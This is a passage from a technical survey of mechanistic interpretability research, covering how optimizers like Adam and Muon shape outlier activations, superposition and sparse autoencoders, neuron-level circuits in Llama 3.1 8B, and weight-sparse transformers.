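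The earlier argument that neural collapse leaves the orientation of the class means to chance assumed gradient descent, and it fails for Adam. Singh's results are about weights, so they don't show whether Adam changes the orientation.

### Replacing the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus tested the optimizer's effect by training the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. For a stream of 512 coordinates, an excess kurtosis of 100 would correspond to a participation ratio of about 5. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison takes a lot of compute for large models.

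They consider the result conclusive, and it is strong evidence for their model. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of Adam's separate scales, because gradient descent also lacks Adam's ability to adapt its step size during training. Singh's shared-scale Adam would be a useful third condition. In an artificial task where several matrices fit the data equally well, Singh gradually changed Adam's scaling from one scale per weight to one shared scale. The error in recovering the intended matrix fell from 0.570 to 0.201, so the separate scales made a clear difference in that task.

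*Muon* is a more practical alternative for large models. It treats a layer's update as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, an operation that commutes with rotations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with a single-scale normalisation layer and an extra learned projection after the embeddings. They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam.

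The optimizer accounted for only part of the difference. According to the code page for *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), a model trained with Muon, but without the other two changes, had an excess kurtosis of 361.35. That is 80% lower than with Adam but still far above the chance level. A rotation-invariant optimizer can't remove a preference that comes from the network itself, such as from a separate learned scale for each coordinate.

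Normalisation also affects outliers independently of the choice of axes. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every normalisation layer they tried under Adam, including one that has no learned factors and treats all directions alike. When they kept Adam but removed these layers and stabilised training by other means, kurtosis fell by up to four orders of magnitude. They measured the kurtosis of each neuron's typical size over many inputs, so their values aren't comparable with the other kurtosis values in this report. Adam's separate scales may determine which directions become special, while normalisation influences how extreme the values become.

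He and colleagues also reduced outliers with SOAP, an optimizer that scales combinations of weights. This helps with *quantisation*, which stores numbers at low precision to save memory. In a small model with SOAP and no normalisation layers, 8-bit quantisation raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.71 to 14.87. With the usual design and Adam, perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4.

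*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) provides evidence that the optimizer influences activations more generally. It measured the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, divided by the product of √d and the vector's length, where d is the number of entries. This ratio is 1 if all entries have the same absolute value, about 0.8 for a random direction, and 1/√d for a vector on a single axis. Models trained with a version of Adam had much lower ratios than models trained with Muon, especially for the inputs to their layers.

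Changing the optimizer late in training makes less difference. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with Muon and Adam on eight benchmarks, and reports that activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two, and about the same on the other two. A model may keep the axes it acquired earlier. A commenter on Caples and Neuhaus's result guesses that the same would happen after a switch from Adam to gradient descent, because gradient descent doesn't favour other directions and so wouldn't undo the alignment.

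Some evidence also suggests that outliers do something useful for the model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel from which to produce their answers. The models developed the usual outlier in a fixed coordinate of that channel, at the first token, and a penalty that encouraged sparsity made it larger. The experiment changed the architecture but not the optimizer, so even if a model needs a large activation somewhere, Adam may be what causes it to fall on a single coordinate.

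If one coordinate is large for every input, every raw class mean has a high cosine with that coordinate's axis. High kurtosis alone is therefore not evidence that different classes use different coordinates.

### Pressure towards dense mixtures

Training can also favour directions that involve every neuron, even when there are enough neurons to keep features apart. For example, a toy network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, represented its inputs with waves of two frequencies. Its four embedding coordinates were enough to store the frequencies separately, but every coordinate mixed both. Multiplying the embedding by a suitable matrix, and compensating in the next layer, separated the frequencies without changing the outputs. It also made the next layer's weights sparse and easier to interpret.

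An informal explanation credits cross-entropy and weight decay. Once a classifier is usually right, it can lower its cross-entropy further by making all its scores larger, while weight decay limits the size of the weights. Consider two features that pass through two linear layers. If both layers use the identity matrix, the features come out unchanged. If both use

H = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

the first layer mixes the features and the second separates them again, but they come out twice as large, since HH = 2I. No weight is larger than before. With four features, a similar matrix of ones and minus ones makes them four times as large.

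The argument works if each individual weight is limited, but ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. The two dense matrices have eight entries of size 1, so their squared entries sum to 8. Two diagonal matrices with √2 on the diagonal also double the features, and their squared entries sum to 8 too. Cross-entropy with ordinary weight decay therefore favours neither the sparse nor the dense solution, as the rotation proof for neural collapse implies.

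Adam might supply the missing preference. Singh notes that several papers describe it as taking the steepest step under a norm that measures a matrix's largest entry. Under that norm, a dense matrix is no larger than a sparse one with the same largest entry. This explanation is speculative, and the toy result concerns features in one very small network.

A ReLU between the two layers can destroy information. The first H turns the features (1, 3) into (4, −2), and the ReLU turns this into (4, 0). Applying H again and halving gives (2, 2), so the difference between the features is lost. The network can avoid this by adding a bias of 3 to both neurons before the ReLU, which gives (7, 1), and subtracting the 3 after it. Elhage and colleagues' input-copying network worked in much the same way, with all its biases positive.

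Class means in such a layer would resemble the rotated code with 2 added to every entry, so every neuron would be active for every class. A ReLU can therefore prevent dense mixtures only if the task requires its nonlinearity, as computing absolute values does, or if large activations are penalized, as they are in Hong and Ling's model of the last hidden layer.

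## Neurons, learned dictionaries and class-mean directions in transformers

To measure class means in a language model, one must first decide what counts as a class, because the model doesn't sort its inputs into classes such as "cat" and "dog". One option is to define the class by the next token. The class mean for "dog" is then the average activation vector over all the places in the text where "dog" comes next, such as after "the friendly" in "the friendly dog". The other option is to use a labelled concept, such as being an animal or being plural, and average over the words that have this property. The word "dog" would then count towards the class mean for "animal".

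### When the next token is the class

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) used the first definition to look for neural collapse. They trained language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on simple children's stories. The stories contained 29,233 distinct tokens, while the models' last layers had 64 to 1,024 coordinates.

These conditions are bad for collapse. There are far more classes than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training stops long before the model predicts every token correctly. The same text can also continue in several ways. Over half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. The model computes the same activation vector for this opening every time, so this vector counts towards the class means of the comma and of every other token that follows the opening.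 If every class collapsed to a single point, all of these tokens would have the same class mean.

A simplex ETF in 1,024 dimensions can have at most 1,025 classes. Any 29,233 directions in that space have a root-mean-square pairwise cosine of at least 0.03. The tokens also can't each have their own neuron axis, since 1,024 axes give only 2,048 directions, counting both signs. Each token could still have its own combination of neurons, since there are 523,776 ways to choose two of the 1,024 coordinates.

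The models nevertheless moved partway towards collapse as they became larger and trained for longer. Activation vectors gathered more closely around their class means, and the readout agreed more often with the nearest class mean. The class means also spread more evenly over all directions. The average cosine between centred means fell to about 0.001, but the cosines didn't become more equal by Wu and Papyan's measure. Wu and Papyan suggest that the overlap became concentrated in certain pairs of tokens, but their measure divides the standard deviation of the cosines by the average, so it also rises when the average approaches zero. The readout weights didn't become reliably more parallel to the class means in larger models.

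Some of these properties were related to performance even among models of the same size. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, those with more evenly spread class means tended to predict new text better. But all the measures use distances and angles, so they can't show whether any token's class mean lies near a neuron axis.

### A concept as the difference between two class means

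For a labelled concept with two sides, such as singular and plural, researchers often subtract one class mean from the other. With N pairs of words w⁺ and w⁻, the *difference-of-means direction* is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h(wᵢ⁺) − h(wᵢ⁻)) = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

With only two classes, the global mean lies halfway between μ⁺ and μ⁻, so the centred class means are v/2 and −v/2. They therefore make the same angle with a neuron axis as v does, apart from sign.

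The raw means can have quite different angles, because subtracting one from the other removes whatever they share, as centring does. This matters especially in the residual stream, where a few coordinates are very large for most inputs, probably because of the Adam optimiser.

### Five features in two dimensions

The main argument for considering directions other than individual neurons is superposition. A layer with two neurons can represent five features if each has its own direction in the plane, 72 degrees from the next. Feature 1 is then (1, 0), feature 2 is (0.31, 0.95), feature 3 is (−0.81, 0.59), and features 4 and 5 mirror features 3 and 2 below the horizontal axis. The next layer can find which feature is active by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each of the five directions, subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU.

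| Active features | Activation vector | Products with the five directions | After subtraction and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 0, 0.69, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The method works when only one feature is active. When features 1 and 3 are active together, their sum points in the direction of feature 2, so the next layer detects a feature that isn't there. Such errors matter little if features are rarely active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks learned arrangements like this one when features were rarely active.

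Neuron 1 responds strongly to feature 1, less strongly to features 2 and 5, and negatively to features 3 and 4. Rotating the basis can't give each feature its own axis, because a plane has only two perpendicular axes and there are five features. Superposition is therefore an argument for a dictionary with more directions than neurons, not just a different orthonormal basis.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

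An SAE learns such a dictionary from a large collection of activation vectors x. It first calculates the strength of each dictionary entry and then adds up the corresponding directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is one of the learned directions, and f has many more entries than x. In the simplest version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second the total strength of the active entries.

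In the example with five features, a dictionary of neuron axes with both signs can reconstruct feature 3 perfectly, but it needs two entries with a total strength of 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40. A dictionary that contains feature 3's own direction needs one entry of strength 1. The penalty therefore favours the five feature directions over the neuron axes.

The same penalty can produce misleading directions. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular features, and every dog has both at strength 1. Representing a dog with two separate dictionary entries takes a total strength of 2, while a single entry halfway between them takes only 1.41. The SAE may therefore learn a "dog" direction that includes the animal part, leaving its "animal" entry at zero for dogs. Researchers call this *absorption*. A related problem is *splitting*, in which several narrower directions replace one general feature.

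Aryaman Arora and colleagues list both problems in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They add that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret, and that using learned dictionaries to follow a model through training takes extra computation. As described earlier, many SAE directions also fail to reappear when the random seed changes. These faults make it important to measure how much SAEs improve on neurons, though they don't prove that neurons are better.

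### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues made that comparison for *circuits*, the small sets of units that a model relies on for a task. Their main experiments used the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Each of its layers contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which takes the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream and computes the outputs of 14,336 neurons, called the *MLP activations*. Another matrix converts these activations into 4,096 numbers, called the *MLP output*, which the layer adds to the stream.

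The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence types, the experiment had these steps:

1. On 300 training pairs, estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb.
2. Keep the k units with the highest scores.
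3. On 40 held-out pairs, replace every other unit's value with its average and measure the preference that remains.
4. Do the reverse, replacing only the k chosen units with their averages.

The preference is the difference between the two verbs' scores. If it is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit at its average and 4.6 with only the chosen units intact, the circuit has a *faithfulness* of (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. The reverse test gives *completeness*, which is ideally 0 despite the name, because removing a complete circuit should remove the whole preference.

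Circuits made of MLP outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made of MLP activations (the neurons) to achieve similar results. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs in earlier work therefore came from comparing them with MLP outputs. But neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE directions did.

The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they scored units. They had first used *integrated gradients*, which moves a unit's value in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other and averages the gradient over those steps. They then switched to *RelP*, which freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and part of the activation function at their values for the current sentence. It multiplies the change in each unit's value by the unit's gradient in this simplified model.

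RelP also needs a correction because Llama's MLP multiplies two numbers to get each neuron's output. If they are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 twice, for a total of 24. Halving each contribution brings the total back to 12.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as few units as SAE circuits needed. MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the training data had no matched pairs.

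Individual neurons could also have large effects. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital. The selected neurons are easier to interpret than a typical part of the circuit because the researchers chose them for their descriptions.

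### Why the choice of layer decides the result

A neuron adds a vector of 4,096 weights, multiplied by the neuron's output, to the residual stream. If "parent" and "parents" differed only in the output of one neuron, only one MLP activation would differ, but all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output could change. A circuit made of MLP outputs would therefore need many more units than one made of MLP activations to describe the same difference.

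An activation function acts on each MLP neuron separately, but not on the coordinates of the MLP output. Whether individual neurons or coordinates form a good basis can therefore differ between these two points, even though they are only one matrix multiplication apart.

The main experiments compare MLP activations with outputs, which differ in basis but also in the number of units and where the intervention occurs. They don't include a random rotation of the activations, which would isolate the effect of the basis.

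The experiments also test circuits, not class means. A small circuit means that few neurons matter for the choice of verb, but other neurons may still respond differently to singular and plural subjects. For example, if the difference between the plural and singular means is (2, 2, 2, 2) but the next layer uses only neuron 1, the circuit contains one neuron, while the class-mean difference has a participation ratio of 4.

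### Reading categories from the signs of coordinates

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, comes closer to measuring class means along individual coordinates. In this work from Amazon Web Services, each token in the vocabulary goes through a language model on its own, and the method keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the residual stream. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or colours, there are 50 example tokens. If a coordinate is positive for a share p of the examples and a share q of the vocabulary, its score is

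AUC = (1 + |p − q|)/2.

The score is 0.5 if the sign is unrelated to the category and 1 if it separates the category perfectly. The method keeps coordinates with a score of at least 0.75 and records the more typical sign for each. These signs form the category's *prototype*. The method classifies a new token by counting how many of its signs agree with the prototype.

The method is closely related to class means. If we replace every activation with +1 or −1, the category's mean on a coordinate is 2p − 1 and the vocabulary's mean is 2q − 1. Their difference is 2(p − q), so the method selects the coordinates where the two means differ by at least 1.

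In four language models, the best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC between 0.77 and 0.84, while whole prototypes reached 0.975 to 0.993. For one Gemma model, Nalagatla found that prototypes of about 200 coordinates had an average AUC of 0.952, against 0.824 for the best single SAE direction. This comparison is unequal because a prototype uses about 200 numbers and a single SAE direction gives one. A classifier trained on 20 SAE directions reached 0.958.

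The result is also not evidence that categories have their own neurons. A vector with equal weights on 200 of 2,560 coordinates has a cosine of at most 0.07 with any coordinate axis, about the same maximum as a random direction. Nalagatla calls the classifiers trained on these activations "axis-aligned" because their weights have the same signs as the prototypes, but such a classifier combines many coordinates into one direction, which can be far from every axis.

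The controls include random sets of example tokens, untrained models and shuffled weights, but not a random rotation of the trained activations. The omission matters because many weak coordinates can together make a strong classifier. Suppose that, after a rotation, 1,000 independent coordinates each have the expected sign for 65% of animal tokens and 50% of other tokens. The share of matching signs would then average 0.65 for animal tokens and 0.50 for the others, with a standard deviation below 0.02 in both groups. A prototype with a threshold low enough to include these coordinates would separate the two groups almost perfectly, even though no individual coordinate is special.

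Nalagatla also reversed the signs of a prototype's coordinates while the model was running. This usually lowered the scores of the category's tokens by 5 to 24 points, much more than reversing the same number of random coordinates did. The effect appeared only when the intervention changed more than about 200 to 500 coordinates. Forcing the coordinates to their expected signs had little effect, which Nalagatla takes as evidence that signs matter and magnitudes don't. But the two interventions change the activations by very different amounts. For example, changing 3 to −3 moves a coordinate by 6, while forcing it to be positive leaves it at 3.

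The same method was used to score coordinates in two vision transformers on 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes. At least one coordinate scored above 0.70 for 11 groups in the transformer trained with class labels and for 9 groups in the one trained without them. These scores are weak evidence for small groups, because chance alone can produce high ones. For example, there were only 11 flower images. If signs were random, about nine of the 768 coordinates would have the same sign on at least ten of those images, which is enough for a score of 0.70. The 118 dog images are more informative. The best coordinate for dogs scored 0.76 in the transformer trained with labels and 0.67 in the other, compared with about 0.58 expected by chance. Some coordinates therefore distinguish dogs from other images, but random directions might do so equally well.

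### Difference-of-means vectors and high-variance directions

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, calculated difference-of-means vectors in 17 language models for 27 concepts, including male and female, countries and capitals, and verb endings. They compared these vectors with a learned basis rather than with neuron axes. The basis consists of the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix of the readout weights, which contain one vector for each token. Its "high-variance" directions are those along which the readout weights are largest on average.

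They added up the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance until these contained half of a concept vector's squared length, then recorded the fraction of the total variance these eigenvectors accounted for. For example, four eigenvectors might account for 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the variance. A vector with 10%, 10%, 30% and 50% of its squared length along them reaches half at the third eigenvector, which gives a value of 0.95. A vector spread evenly over all four reaches half at the second, which gives 0.80.

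The concept vectors averaged 0.93 and random directions averaged 0.76, so the concept vectors tended to avoid high-variance directions. However, the values were almost the same in two small Llama models, and in OLMoE the concept vectors had a lower value than random directions.

Subtraction could produce this pattern artificially by removing what the two words in a pair share, so Acharya and colleagues also tested SAE directions and trained classifiers. They used a second measure that is negative when a vector favours low-variance directions. Classifiers in the Qwen2.5-3B model scored −0.185, which they count as support. But random directions in the same model score −0.175, so the classifiers provide almost no additional evidence. The SAE results are somewhat stronger, at −0.19 to −0.28.

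We can't infer from this finding whether concepts align with neurons, because the eigenvectors rotate along with the residual stream and the readout weights. A concept vector could have little overlap with high-variance directions whether it lies on one coordinate axis or spreads over thousands.

The random directions serve as a control for the learned basis, because randomly rotating a concept vector is the same as choosing a random direction. Acharya and colleagues explicitly used random rotations only in a different test, on transferring concepts between languages. They aligned the two languages' activations after rescaling them along the eigenvectors. This beat a simpler method in 50.3% of comparisons, and in 51.0% when they randomly rotated the eigenvectors, so the specific eigenvectors gave no measurable advantage for that task.

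### Training concepts onto neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the neuron basis meaningful during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each measured point.

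Unlike ordinary weight decay, a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the existing axes. A neuron needs one nonzero weight to read a concept from a single coordinate of the residual stream, but four if the concept is spread over four coordinates. The limit therefore favours solutions that keep each concept on few neurons and coordinates.

In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP combined the token embeddings into two signals. One was positive for both types of opening mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The whole circuit had 12 units and 9 connections. The second signal is a single coordinate whose sign separates the two classes, single and double marks.

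Across 20 such tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same training loss. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable remains difficult. As a possible way around these limits, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

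A 2026 replication also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but cast doubt on whether those circuits reflect what the model does. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues search for a small set of units that performs well when all other units are fixed at their averages. The replication mostly used zero instead, and found that such a search could produce circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 units achieved over 95% accuracy on this nonsense task, compared with about 10 units for choosing the right pronoun.

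In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the examples used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right in 81% of those cases. Some units also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

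These failures are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. The replication's use of zeros may have made them worse, as noted in its conclusions. The neuron circuits in Llama also depend on fixing other units at their averages. But Arora and colleagues rank units by their estimated contributions instead of searching directly for a set that performs well, so they are less likely to select a combination that works by accident.

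Whether concepts align with individual neurons in a sparse model is a separate question, and researchers can investigate it without extracting a circuit. Gao and colleagues checked what some of their units responded to across the training data as a whole, and found that only some of those units had a single consistent meaning.
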